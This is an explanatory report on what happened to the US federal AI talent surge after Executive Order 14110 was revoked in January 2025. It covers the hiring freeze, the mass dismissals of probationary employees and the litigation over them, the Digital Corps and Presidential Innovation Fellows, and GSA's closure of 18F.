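# What happened to the US federal AI talent surge after January 2025

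## The talent surge and the end of its mandate

The National AI Talent Surge was a campaign to hire people with AI skills into the US federal government. President Joe Biden launched it on 30 October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, a directive on the development and use of AI, and a White House task force coordinated it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and froze most civilian hiring the same day. The next month, his administration began mass dismissals of recent federal hires, and many of the surge's recruits lost their jobs or left. By the end of 2025 the administration was recruiting technologists again, under a new programme called Tech Force.

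An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch agencies. It does not need a vote in Congress, but it cannot provide new funding, and the next president can revoke it. What agencies do under an order often has its own legal basis in a statute, a regulation or an employee's appointment, which remains in place after the order is revoked. Some parts of the talent surge had such a basis, and others depended on the order alone.

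### The task force and its instructions

In section 10.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave two White House offices 45 days to plan the surge: the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management. They had to choose the areas of government most in need of AI staff, the skills to look for and the quickest ways to hire.

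Within the same 45 days the White House deputy chief of staff for policy had to convene an AI and Technology Talent Task Force. Its members included:

- the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency
- the director of Technology Transformation Services (TTS), the technology arm of the General Services Administration (GSA)
- the president's head of personnel
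- people from the government's existing technology fellowships
- representatives of the councils of agency personnel chiefs, data officers and AI officials

The task force's job was to speed up and count the hiring, spread good practice, and report to the president within 180 days. Agencies and fellowship programmes did the hiring.

The deputy chief of staff convened the group on 17 November 2023, according to *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The group met weekly at first and monthly from February 2024. The auditors selected 13 of the order's requirements on AI management and talent, all due by the end of March 2024, and found that all 13 had been fully implemented. They checked whether officials could document each step. For recruitment, that step was to draw up plans and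 begin carrying them out, so the audit is weak evidence of how many people were hired.

### Hiring authorities

Federal agencies must normally rate and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. With direct-hire authority, an agency can skip these steps and hire any qualified applicant after giving public notice, as OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* explains. On 29 December 2023, OPM granted this authority across the government for AI work in four occupations: IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and management and program analysts. The grant covered grades 9 to 15, the middle and upper part of the main federal pay scale. It was to run until the end of 2028 unless OPM ended it sooner, GAO reported.

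Agencies used direct hire for about 30% of their advertisements for AI and related jobs after the order, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's report to the president, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The task force also counted data scientists and operations researchers among the occupations covered.

OPM's December memorandum also allowed agencies to make temporary appointments through the excepted service, the part of the civil service outside the usual competitive hiring rules. Agencies could fill these posts quickly and adjust the qualifications they asked for. The appointments could last up to four years, according to the task force. They were only for staff who would help carry out Executive Order 14110, whereas direct hire depended on the occupation. This difference mattered when the order was revoked in January 2025.

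OPM added guidance on pay in February 2024, pointing agencies to recruitment and retention bonuses, student loan repayment and remote work. The task force conceded that government could not match private salaries for technical roles.

### Who came in, and through which channel

Most recruits joined agencies directly. Others came through three programmes that hire technologists for the government at large. The U.S. Digital Service, then part of the Executive Office of the President, took on senior engineers and designers to repair public-facing services. The Presidential Innovation Fellows, at TTS, placed experienced technologists in agencies as advisers for a year. The U.S. Digital Corps, also at TTS, gave people early in their careers a two-year fellowship that led to a permanent job. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force reported these figures in April 2024:

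| Channel | Hired 30 Oct 2023 to 31 Mar 2024 | Planned Apr to Aug 2024 | Planned Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies hiring directly | more than 150 | no figure | more than 500 |
| U.S. Digital Service | 1 | 7 | undecided |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 | undecided |
| U.S. Digital Corps | 0 | 52 | undecided |
| Total | more than 172 | more than 72 | more than 500 |

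The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was using direct hire to recruit fifty technologists for its own AI Corps, to work on air travel, border security, child exploitation and cyber defence. The task force did not list the Corps separately. Its recruits are presumably counted among the agencies' hires, since the department hired them.

Agencies supplied their own numbers. The figure of 500 excludes the Defense Department, which planned to hire over 2,500 people in AI and related roles by fiscal year 2024 and over 9,000 by fiscal year 2025. The civilian agencies told the task force they needed over 350 more people than they planned to hire.

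The count passed 200 later in 2024. In November, OPM (2024) reported that over 250 "AI Practitioners" had been brought in over the past year, with no breakdown by channel. That is only slightly more than the April figures implied. Agencies had already hired more than 150 people by the end of March, and the three programmes expected to reach 94 between them by the end of the summer (the 22 in the table's first column plus the 72 in its second), which makes about 244 even without further agency hiring. Either the agencies hired very few more people between April and November, or the programmes missed their targets, or OPM was counting a narrower group. In any case, the surge was far short of 500 additional hires two months before it lost its mandate.

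All of these figures include people other than AI engineers. The task force was recruiting for "AI and AI-enabling roles", a term from OMB guidance that covers anyone "whose contributions are important for successful and responsible AI outcomes". That included data scientists and software engineers, but also economists and sociologists studying the effects of AI, product managers, program managers, privacy and civil rights lawyers, and technical recruiters. The two GSA fellowships, for example, expected to take on 114 technologists in 2024, and classed more of them as AI-enabling (51) than as AI-specific (35).

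Agencies had more trouble finding money and posts than applicants. The two GSA fellowships alone received over 2,500 applications for AI roles in the two weeks after Biden signed the order. But when the task force surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, over half thought their organisation lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI, according to *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024, full text archived by AGORA). The task force recommended that Congress fund the work and pointed to Biden's budget request, which included $20 million for AI and technology staff at the U.S. Digital Service and $8 million for digital teams at eleven agencies.

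### The revocation

Trump ended the mandate through Executive Order 14148, published as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It revoked 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110, listed as item (ggg). The opening section gives reasons for the revocations as a group, mainly diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and does not mention AI. The order also revoked Biden's orders on diversity in the federal workforce and on the White House Gender Policy Council, both of which the task force had cited as reasons to recruit from a wide pool.

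Revoking Biden's order left in place what agencies had already done under it. In section 3(b) of the revoking order, Trump separately told the directors of his Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review all actions taken under the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also says that the repeal nullified Biden's order but did not address agency actions taken under it.

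Three days later, on 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 5 required his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser to review every policy, directive, regulation and other action taken under the revoked Executive Order 14110 and identify any that stood in the way of American AI dominance. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those where the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The order does not mention hiring or the task force.

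Executive Order 14148 ended the surge's mandate, and Executive Order 14179 began the review of what remained. Section 5 of Executive Order 14179 treats the revocation as already done. Accounts of the surge sometimes name the wrong order, as Trump himself did in his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which credits Executive Order 14179 with revoking his predecessor's policy.

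### The hiring freeze

The memorandum Trump signed alongside the revocation mattered more than the revocation itself to anyone still hoping to be hired. The Federal Register's *Hiring Freeze* (2025) barred agencies from filling any civilian position that was vacant at noon on 20 January 2025 and from creating new ones. This interfered with agencies' plans to make 500 or more hires through September 2025, a period with more than eight months left, and would have done so even if Biden's order had stayed in force.

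The hiring freeze had broad exemptions. Trump exempted the armed forces and any position related to immigration enforcement, national security or public safety. That wording could have covered some AI work at Homeland Security and Defense. OPM could grant other exemptions. The freeze also allowed political appointments and appointments to Schedule A, a class of excepted-service jobs. The surge's temporary appointments were Schedule A appointments, so the terms of the freeze still allowed them.

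Trump's freeze was to end once OMB produced a plan for shrinking the workforce, due within 90 days, except at the Internal Revenue Service, where it would last longer. On 17 April, three days before that deadline, he extended the freeze to 15 July in the White House's *Extension of Hiring Freeze* (2025). On 7 July he renewed the limits until 15 October but loosened them considerably. Under the White House's *Ensuring Accountability and Prioritizing Public Safety in Federal Hiring* (2025), a department's head, its chief of staff or another presidential appointee could approve a hire in writing, and the hire could proceed one business day after OPM received a copy of the approval.

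On 15 October Trump replaced the temporary limits with a system that has no end date. Executive Order 14356, *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (White House, 2025), requires each agency to write an annual staffing plan with OPM and OMB and to set up a committee of senior officials, including the deputy head and the chief of staff, to approve every vacancy it wants to fill. Department heads can approve individual hires outside the system. Schedule A is no longer on the list of blanket exceptions, though agency heads can still approve non-career appointments.

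Reporters disagreed about whether this ended the freeze. FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Changes* described the freeze as extended indefinitely, while *Trump puts political appointees in charge of hiring feds* (Bogardus, 2025) described it as ending and being replaced by tighter political control. The text partly supports both accounts. It keeps the ban on filling vacancies but provides a regular way around it, which makes the arrangement closer to a permit system than to a freeze.

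By mid-2026 Trump had "largely lifted" the freeze, according to NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again* (2026). The government advertised over 104,000 jobs in the first five months of 2026, compared with about 68,900 in the last five months of 2025, which included a government shutdown. These figures count advertisements, not hires. By then OPM was pressing agencies to recruit technology and AI staff in their fiscal year 2027 plans, as FEDmanager's *OPM Pushes Agencies to Prioritize Tech Hiring in New Workforce Planning Guidance* (2026) reported.

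### What lapsed and what survived

The task force ended with the order that created it. Section 10.2(b) of that order was its only basis, and neither of Trump's January orders provided a new one. The requirement to track AI hiring and report on it to the president ended at the same time, which is one reason later counts of the recruits are so hard to reconcile.

The direct-hire authority probably survived. It rests on federal hiring regulations and OPM's own grant, so revoking Biden's order did not cancel it, and the grant had almost four years left to run. In undated guidance, *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology Cyber Artificial Intelligence*, OPM refers to the governmentwide direct-hire authority it has granted for certain AI positions. A June 2026 vacancy notice from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Supervisory Program Analyst (Artificial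 Intelligence)* (2026), includes "DHA", the usual abbreviation for direct-hire authority, in its reference number. Program analyst is one of the occupations in the 2023 grant. However, agencies have several direct-hire authorities and the reference number does not identify which one OMB used, so the vacancy's connection to the 2023 grant is likely but undocumented.

No available documents establish whether the excepted-service authority remained in force. The underlying regulation did not depend on Biden, but OPM had opened the authority to carry out his Executive Order 14110, which was revoked on 20 January 2025. It is hard to see how an agency could have justified a new appointment on that ground afterwards.

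The requirement for each agency to have a chief AI officer, a senior official responsible for AI, survived the revocation of Biden's order. That order had told OMB to impose the requirement, and OMB did so in its own guidance, memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024, which the revocation did not cancel. On 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in Executive Order 14179, OMB replaced that guidance with memorandum M-25-21. Agencies must still appoint a chief AI officer under it, according to the summary in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* adds that OMB's director had 90 days to form a council of these officers, much like the one OMB had convened under Biden in December 2023. OMB also used M-25-21 to tell agencies to recruit AI practitioners, the same kind of people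 the surge had sought. The new administration had ended the surge less than eleven weeks earlier, and its hiring freeze was still in effect.

Neither order removed the people already hired. They held their jobs under civil service law, and their job security depended on the type of appointment. Probationary employees, who are in the first period of a federal job, usually one or two years, have little protection against dismissal. Term employees have appointments with a fixed end date, which an agency can let expire. To cut the jobs of permanent staff past probation, an agency has to use a reduction in force, the formal layoff procedure in which it abolishes positions and follows set rules about who is laid off first.

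The surge's recruits were unusually exposed to losing their jobs. The surge was less than fifteen months old when Trump took office, so every recruit with a two-year probationary period was still serving it, as was everyone with a one-year period who had started after the third week of January 2024. The Digital Corps fellows due to start in the summer of 2024 would have been only months into their jobs. The 21 Presidential Innovation Fellows in the April 2024 count held year-long posts that would expire by the end of March 2025 unless renewed.

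## The February 2025 dismissals of recent hires

How easily an agency could dismiss a surge recruit in February 2025 depended mostly on when the recruit had started. GovExec's *GSA announces 11 new Presidential Innovation Fellows to focus on AI* (2024) reported that GSA named eleven fellows in June 2024, the first group to work only on AI. Anyone who started that month had about eight months' service by mid-February and was still on probation, whether the period lasted one year or two. Someone hired in December 2023, in the surge's first weeks, had completed a one-year probation two months before the dismissals, but a two-year probation would have lasted until December 2025.

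A few more weeks of service could decide whether an employee was dismissed. WTOP's *'I am not going to go quietly'* (2025) describes Rachel, a health IT specialist who would have completed her first year at the Department of Health and Human Services on 24 March 2025. In February the department put her on leave, with dismissal to follow in a month. The story does not connect her job with the surge, but many surge recruits were in the same position.

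Earlier government service did not protect employees who were new to their jobs. Some of the technologists GSA dismissed had only moved from another agency or from another post inside GSA, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to cut at least 100 employees, feds inside the agency say* (2025).

### OPM's list and its deadlines

The fullest account of how the dismissals came about is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), which Judge William Alsup issued on 12 September and based largely on OPM's emails. The dismissals followed an instruction separate from the revocation of Biden's AI order, although both date from 20 January. That day, OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell, told agencies to submit a list of all their probationary employees by 24 January and to decide promptly whether to keep them. OPM then asked for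 updated lists, sometimes daily, and for an explanation whenever an agency wanted to keep someone.

On 12 February OPM told agencies to dismiss "those you know you wish to separate from" by the end of the next day. On 14 February it moved the deadline to Monday 17 February and broadened the instruction to cover every probationary employee whom agencies had not identified as mission-critical. OPM reserved this exemption for the highest performers in "mission critical" areas.

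Agencies had to ask for exemptions. On 24 January, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, told OPM that the board had decided to keep all 20 of its probationary employees. That did not settle the matter, and she wrote again on 5 February to explain that 13 of them were working on a recent air collision in Washington. An OPM adviser, Noah Peters, then wrote to a colleague that it was "fine to exempt them". OPM also exempted several of the Justice Department's litigation offices and later its probationary attorneys.

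An agency could presumably have made a similar case for its AI engineers. Alsup mentions no such request in his order, but he found that the government had left many exemption decisions out of the documents it gave him, so an agency may still have made one.

OPM supplied a template for the dismissal letters, in which the agency told each recipient that it had made its decision "based on your performance". OPM had told agencies that they must cite performance or conduct, but that the employee did not need to have had a poor rating. Alsup found no mention of poor performance by any dismissed employee in the government's documents.

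The government argued that OPM had only given guidance and that each agency had made its own decisions. It pointed out that OPM had advised agencies in December 2023, under Biden, to make active use of probationary periods, and that the Justice Department had kept all its probationary staff. Alsup answered that the 2023 advice had no lists, deadlines or template letter, and that the Justice Department had needed OPM's permission.

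The best evidence for his view comes from the National Science Foundation. Its officials told staff on 18 February that they had decided to keep all their probationary employees, but that OPM had directed otherwise late on Friday 14 February. "There's no negotiation," they said. The foundation rehired these employees within days of Alsup's first ruling that the directive was probably unlawful. Officials elsewhere gave similar accounts. In an earlier memorandum, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) quoted the personnel chief of the Department of Veterans Affairs, who testified to Congress under oath that there had been "direction from the Office of Personnel Management".

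### How many people agencies dismissed

In March 2025, 18 agencies had to tell a Maryland court how many probationary employees they had dismissed. States Newsroom's *Fired fed workers won their jobs back, but many linger* (2025) puts the total at 24,418, while FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements* puts it at 24,813, based on the same filings. Alsup later gave a figure of 25,406 for federal agencies as a whole. Given these counts, "about 25,000" is a reasonable estimate.

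The Treasury and Agriculture departments accounted for more than half of the dismissals. The risk to an individual varied enormously between agencies, as the figures reported by States Newsroom make clear for those that also gave their total number of probationary employees:

| Agency | Probationary employees | Dismissed by mid-March 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and Urban Development | 549 | 312 | 57% |
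| Treasury | 16,663 | 7,605 | 46% |
| General Services Administration | 812 | 366 | 45% |
| Health and Human Services | 8,466 | 3,248 (put on leave) | 38% |
| Commerce | about 9,000 | 791 | 9% |
| Veterans Affairs | about 46,000 | 1,683 | 4% |

A probationary employee at GSA was thus about twelve times as likely to lose their job as one at Veterans Affairs. This was bad for the surge, because GSA employed both the Digital Corps and the Presidential Innovation Fellows. But most surge recruits had joined other agencies directly. The reported totals do not separate AI staff, or technologists of any kind, from other employees, so they cannot be used to count the surge recruits who lost their jobs.

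### Reinstatement, paid leave and the appeals

On 13 March 2025, two federal judges ordered agencies to reinstate dismissed employees. Alsup's order, in a case brought by unions and non-profit groups, covered six departments (Agriculture, Defense, Energy, Interior, Treasury and Veterans Affairs). Judge James Bredar's order, in a Maryland case brought by 19 states and the District of Columbia, covered 18 agencies. Only Bredar's order applied to GSA, according to GovExec's *The Trump administration is taking steps to comply with court orders*.

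The judges had different reasons. Alsup thought OPM had no power to direct dismissals at other agencies. Bredar thought the dismissals were actually layoffs, or "reductions in force". If so, the agencies should have followed the layoff rules, which include warning state governments when a layoff affects at least 50 employees in one area.

Bredar allowed agencies to put people on paid leave instead of returning them to work, and most did. By 17 March the 18 agencies had placed almost 19,000 people on leave, many with no return date. The agencies argued that full reinstatement meant new badges, equipment, training and security clearances for people whom an appeals court might let them dismiss again weeks later. Alsup objected that putting people on leave en masse would not restore the public services his order was meant to protect. Justice Department lawyers called the leave an "intermediate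 measure" on the way to full duty, CBS News reported. One employee on leave told CBS he was spending much of his time looking for another job.

The leave did restore people's income. Hersey (2025) reported from the court documents that reinstated workers were also owed back pay from the date of their dismissal.

The government appealed both orders. On 26 March the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, refused to suspend Alsup's order, which the government estimated covered 16,000 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Loses Bid to Stop Rehiring Fired Employees During Appeal* (2025). The Supreme Court suspended the order on 8 April. The next day the Fourth Circuit, which hears appeals from Maryland, suspended Bredar's order, doubting that he had jurisdiction.

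Agencies could now dismiss the same people again, but most did not. Nextgov/FCW's *The Trump administration is considering notifying probationary employees they were fired* (2025) reported that most of the rehired employees were still in their jobs in August 2025, although the departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Housing and Urban Development had dismissed theirs again.

In his final ruling in September, Alsup held that OPM had exceeded its powers, because Congress gives each agency head the authority to hire and fire. He also held that OPM had acted arbitrarily by citing performance without considering anyone's performance. He wrote that he would normally have reinstated the employees, but he declined to do so because the Supreme Court had signalled that it would overturn such an order, and because many of them had found other work or no longer had a post to return to.

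Instead, the judge barred OPM from ordering dismissals at other agencies, except for people it finds unsuitable for federal employment. He also told agencies to correct the dismissed employees' personnel files by 14 November and to tell each employee in writing that performance was not the reason for the dismissal. In an earlier round of letters, agencies had added that they disagreed with the judge, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's mass probationary firings were illegal, judge concludes*, so this time he prohibited any commentary. An agency could avoid sending a letter only by swearing that it had evaluated that particular employee and producing the documents.

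The Fourth Circuit had ordered the dismissal of the Maryland case a week earlier, so Alsup's was the main ruling that remained. The government has asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse it, arguing that OPM acted within its authority, that Alsup had no jurisdiction and that the workers are "simply out of luck", as Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* reported in 2026. The court may be sympathetic. At an earlier argument over Alsup's preliminary orders, one appeals judge pointed out that the agencies, not OPM, had carried out the dismissals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court skeptical of unions’ effort to reverse Trump federal worker firings*. No decision on the appeal of the final ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

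Former employees of Homeland Security and the Interior Department instead took their claims to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, but it ruled that it lacked jurisdiction. Doubleday (2026), in *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling*, reported that they have asked the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's decisions, to overturn the ruling. Like Bredar, they argue that the dismissals were really reductions in force. Meanwhile, the government has maintained in the California case that employees should take such disputes to the civil service bodies, not the district courts.

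### Kupor's lower figure

Scott Kupor, who became OPM's director later in 2025, has given a much lower figure, saying the government had dismissed fewer than 7,000 probationary employees. He also doubted that agencies had let go of AI staff they wanted to keep. His figure cannot be right as a count of the people who received dismissal notices in February and March 2025, because Treasury alone reported 7,605.

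It could be right as a count of the people who stayed dismissed. By FedScoop's tally, agencies had offered reinstatement to 15,499 people because of Bredar's order and to at least 5,925 before it. That leaves at most 3,389 of the 24,813 without an offer. Most of these were probably the 3,248 at Health and Human Services, whom the department had put on leave but not yet removed from the payroll.

If the three departments known to have repeated their dismissals did so for everyone on their original lists, they dismissed 4,351 people a second time, including 3,248 at Health and Human Services, 791 at Commerce and 312 at Housing and Urban Development. Adding people who declined to come back and those whom other agencies dismissed again could still give a total below 7,000. The two figures are therefore compatible if Kupor was counting final departures. This is an inference, and no available account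 of his figure explains what it includes.

Kupor's doubt about AI staff is harder to accept, at least for February, because it assumes that agencies chose whom to lose. The National Science Foundation wanted to keep all its probationary employees but dismissed them anyway. Several GSA employees told Nextgov/FCW that supervisors had no say in who was dismissed or why. Most agencies also kept their reinstated staff after the courts stopped requiring it, which suggests that they had wanted to keep many of these people. None of this evidence is specific to AI staff. The best test is the Digital Corps, because there are figures for a group that the surge recruited.

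### The U.S. Digital Corps

On 13 August 2024, 70 new Digital Corps fellows started two-year fellowships at 19 agencies. More than 40 of them were to work on AI-related projects as part of the talent surge, according to GSA (2024). The programme had received over 2,000 applications, a record. In February 2025, all of these fellows were still on probation.

The fellows worked at agencies such as Homeland Security and the Internal Revenue Service, but GSA employed them, so GSA decided whether they stayed. Before the dismissals, they had 15-minute interviews with Thomas Shedd, the new director of TTS and a former Tesla engineer, or with advisers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort. The advisers gave only their first names, asked about skills and current work, and wanted to see code. Some fellows hesitated to share it because it belonged to other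 agencies. This account comes from a source familiar with the programme, cited in FedScoop's *DOGE ‘touch-base’ sessions with GSA staff preceded probationary terminations, source says*.

The source believed the interviews had influenced the dismissals. A GSA spokesperson said Shedd had wanted to understand the organisation's technical work. Employees elsewhere in TTS saw no pattern in who was leaving. Even if the interviews guided the selection, a 15-minute conversation with a stranger is a poor way to judge a software engineer, and the fellows' supervisors were apparently not involved.

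Calls to the affected staff began on Wednesday 12 February. WIRED reported that GSA had dismissed about 50 of the 70 fellows in the programme's newest cohort, while FedScoop's source said 55 faced termination and 15 would stay.

Yet 71 fellows graduated in late July 2026, the largest class in the programme's history. The programme's director, Kuang (2026), wrote in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 87% of them (about 62 people) were continuing in full-time government jobs. Neither he nor Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* mentioned the previous year's dismissals.

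The most likely explanation is that GSA reinstated the dismissed fellows and then kept them. The agency told the Maryland court that it had put 364 of its 366 dismissed probationary employees on paid leave on 17 March 2025, and that the other two had declined to return. The fellows were GSA employees in their first year, so they should have been among the 366. A notice that GovExec obtained from GSA rescinded the recipient's dismissal and promised leave "until notified otherwise".

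The size of the graduating class also suggests that dismissed fellows were reinstated. The Corps hired no new fellows in 2025 because of the hiring freeze, so almost all the graduates must have come from the 2024 cohort. The 2023 cohort had 48 members and was due to finish in 2025. Even if all 48 had graduated a year late, alongside the 15 fellows GSA had meant to keep, the class would have had only 63 members.

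This is an inference, because no public document tracks the fellows by name from dismissal to graduation. GSA may have withdrawn some of the dismissals before they took effect, and at least one graduate must have come from outside the original 70. No public record shows when those on leave returned to work, but they evidently did, because graduates presented finished projects, including a modernised medical research library and a public dashboard on organ transplants.

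The government may eventually have lost some of these people because of the dismissals. In 2024, 95% of the programme's first graduates planned to stay in government (GSA 2024), compared with 87% of graduates in 2026. Both figures are high, and the difference is about six people in a class of 71. The job market or the wider cuts could explain it as easily as the dismissals.

At the 2026 ceremony, Kupor told the graduates that "this government has starved for talent" and thanked them for their time in government. GSA had dismissed most of their cohort seventeen months earlier, on OPM's instructions.

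### The Presidential Innovation Fellows

GSA also dismissed Presidential Innovation Fellows in February 2025. Nextgov/FCW described a "significant number" of departures across the two fellowships, and WIRED reported dismissals from the Presidential Innovation Fellows program, but neither gave a total for that program alone.

Reinstatement could do much less for these fellows than for the Digital Corps, because anyone who had started a one-year post in June 2024 had about three months left when GSA restored its dismissed staff to the payroll in March 2025. A fellow could have spent all of that time on paid leave. The programme survived, and in 2026 GSA appointed 17 new fellows to ten agencies, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*.

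## 18F, the U.S. Digital Service and the DHS AI Corps

GSA's technology arm, TTS, also housed a consultancy called 18F. GSA closed 18F and laid off all its staff on 1 March 2025, just over two weeks after it began dismissing its recent hires. During those weeks, the U.S. Digital Service, now under DOGE, lost several dozen people to dismissals and resignations. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), members of the AI Corps resigned during 2025. Few people at 18F or the Digital Service were surge recruits, but almost everyone in the AI Corps was, because DHS had created it to hire AI specialists.

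### What 18F did

GSA set up 18F in March 2014 and named it after the address of GSA's headquarters, 1800 F Street. Other agencies paid its engineers, designers and procurement specialists to help them build or buy software. Eaves and Hartley (2025) write in *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* that some of its founders were Presidential Innovation Fellows who wanted to stay in government after their fellowships. Hartley was one of those founders, so the article is partly an insider's defence.

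18F and the U.S. Digital Service began in the same year. The Digital Service had White House backing and sent engineers to troubled projects, sometimes uninvited. 18F worked only with agencies that asked for its help, and tended to join projects earlier.

Under an unusual funding arrangement, GSA lent 18F money to pay its staff, and 18F had to repay it from the fees it charged. When several agencies had the same problem, 18F could build a shared product, which TTS later took over. Cloud.gov, a hosting platform for government websites, began this way. 18F also helped the Internal Revenue Service build Direct File, a free tax-filing website that covered 25 states by early 2025. By its tenth anniversary, 18F had completed 455 projects, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*.

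Few of the people who lost their jobs at 18F could have been surge recruits. Most appear in a class appeal that covers only staff with more than one year of continuous service. To have served that long when the layoff notices went out, they must have started by the end of February 2024, when the surge was four months old. GSA had also dismissed some of the office's newer staff earlier in February 2025. Some of those who lost their jobs may still have been surge recruits, because the task force's category of AI-enabling roles was broad enough to include software engineers and product managers.

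### How GSA closed it

Thomas Shedd, the director of TTS, announced the closure in an email at about 1 a.m. on Saturday 1 March. He wrote that GSA had identified 18F as "non-critical", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F*. The layoff notices were dated 28 February. Staff apparently lost access to their email at once and began phoning each other, according to FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch*. They went on paid leave, and their jobs were due to end 60 days after the notices.

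GSA did not say how many people it had laid off. Two of those laid off told Nextgov/FCW that the number was about 90, while a GSA employee told Federal News Network that it was about 85. Shortly before the layoffs, managers had moved 16 of the office's staff to other jobs in GSA.

Shedd gave three grounds for the decision:

- Trump's order of 11 February, which told agencies to prepare large-scale reductions in force
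- Trump's order of 10 February, which closed the Federal Executive Institute, a leadership school for senior officials
- a GSA memorandum on cutting "non-essential consulting"

Only the first clearly supports a layoff at GSA, and it did not require the agency to choose 18F. The second has no obvious connection to a software team. The third also fits poorly, because GSA had defined non-essential consulting as contracts that produce only a report, research, coaching or an "artifact". 18F did some coaching, but its staff were federal employees who built working software.

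GSA was also under pressure to save money. In early February it had told its managers to halve spending across all programmes and staff. But 18F charged other agencies $250 an hour, and its former employees say these fees covered most of its costs. If so, closing it saved GSA little. The government as a whole would have saved money only if those agencies went without the work or found it more cheaply elsewhere.

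18F had a poor early record. GSA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, found in several audits that 18F had broken federal regulations and GSA's own procedures, and that it cost more than it earned. In 2023 the inspector general also found that agencies using Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, had received false assurances that it met the federal standard for checking users' identities, which it had never met.

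Federal News Network blames 18F for those assurances. This may be unfair, since Login.gov was a product that 18F started and TTS took over. Eaves and Hartley concede that Login.gov had uneven success and that the need to sell its services sometimes kept 18F from working on the most important problems. They are puzzled that the government closed the office instead of reforming it. Federal News Network reports that 18F had regained some of its customers' trust over the previous four years. The published parts of Shedd's email do not mention the audits.

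Lindsay Young, the executive director of 18F, responded on LinkedIn that her team had been "living proof that the talking points of this administration were false", MeriTalk reported. She argued that 18F became a target because it had shown that government could work well.

### The class appeal

On 28 May 2025, Young and four colleagues appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board on behalf of about 80 others, asking for their jobs back with back pay. 18F's *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025) argues that the layoff broke the rules for reductions in force and that its real purpose was retaliation.

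In a normal reduction in force, an agency chooses which jobs to include, known as the competitive area, and ranks the employees in them, partly by length of service. Higher-ranked employees can sometimes take the jobs of lower-ranked colleagues. GSA drew the competitive area around 18F alone and abolished every position in it, so it ranked nobody. In April, its layoff team told staff that it had used "liquidation provisions", under which rankings do not count.

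The former employees argue that GSA should have let them compete for similar jobs elsewhere in the agency. They say that GSA advertised posts much like theirs within about thirty days of the notices, which could be important evidence. In *Losure v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1980), the board held that an agency may not use a reorganisation as a pretext for removing particular people. In a 1984 case against the same commission, the board rejected the claim that there was too little work, because the commission had been creating positions in the employee's division during the layoffs.

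They also argue that GSA did not make the decision itself, as the regulations require it to. This argument resembles Judge Alsup's reasoning about OPM and the probationary dismissals. Shedd's email partly supports them, because he wrote that the decision came with "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership". But he meant leaders of both the administration and GSA, so GSA can cite the same sentence in its defence.

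The former employees claim the administration retaliated against them for their perceived politics, for supporting diversity programmes, and for objecting when Shedd and DOGE staff sought full access to TTS computer systems. They say Shedd had not completed the vetting required for such access.

Their best evidence concerns politics. On 31 January, the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, described 18F as one of the most left-wing units in government and published the names and pictures of some of its staff. Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting effort that GSA was helping to carry out, reposted the article early the next morning and wrote that 18F was "deleted". The layoff notices came four weeks later.

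The posts are evidence of Musk's hostility, but they do not prove that GSA acted on it. The agency was cutting other offices too, and Shedd warned that more changes would follow. The claim about system access is harder to apply to a whole office because, as the former employees acknowledge, not all of them raised objections. They argue that the law also protects people whom an employer associates with whistleblowers.

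The appeal was still before the board on 1 March 2026, the anniversary of the closure, when 18F's former staff published a statement (18F, 2026). They wrote that the administration's new push to hire technologists made it clearer than ever that efficiency had not been the motive for closing the office. By then, many of them had found work in state and local government, non-profits and technology companies.

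The board has had trouble deciding cases of any kind. Trump had dismissed its chairwoman before the group filed its appeal, Newsday noted. By April 2026 the board had only two members and could not rule if either stepped aside. This happened in about 40% of workers' appeals against decisions by the board's own judges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026).

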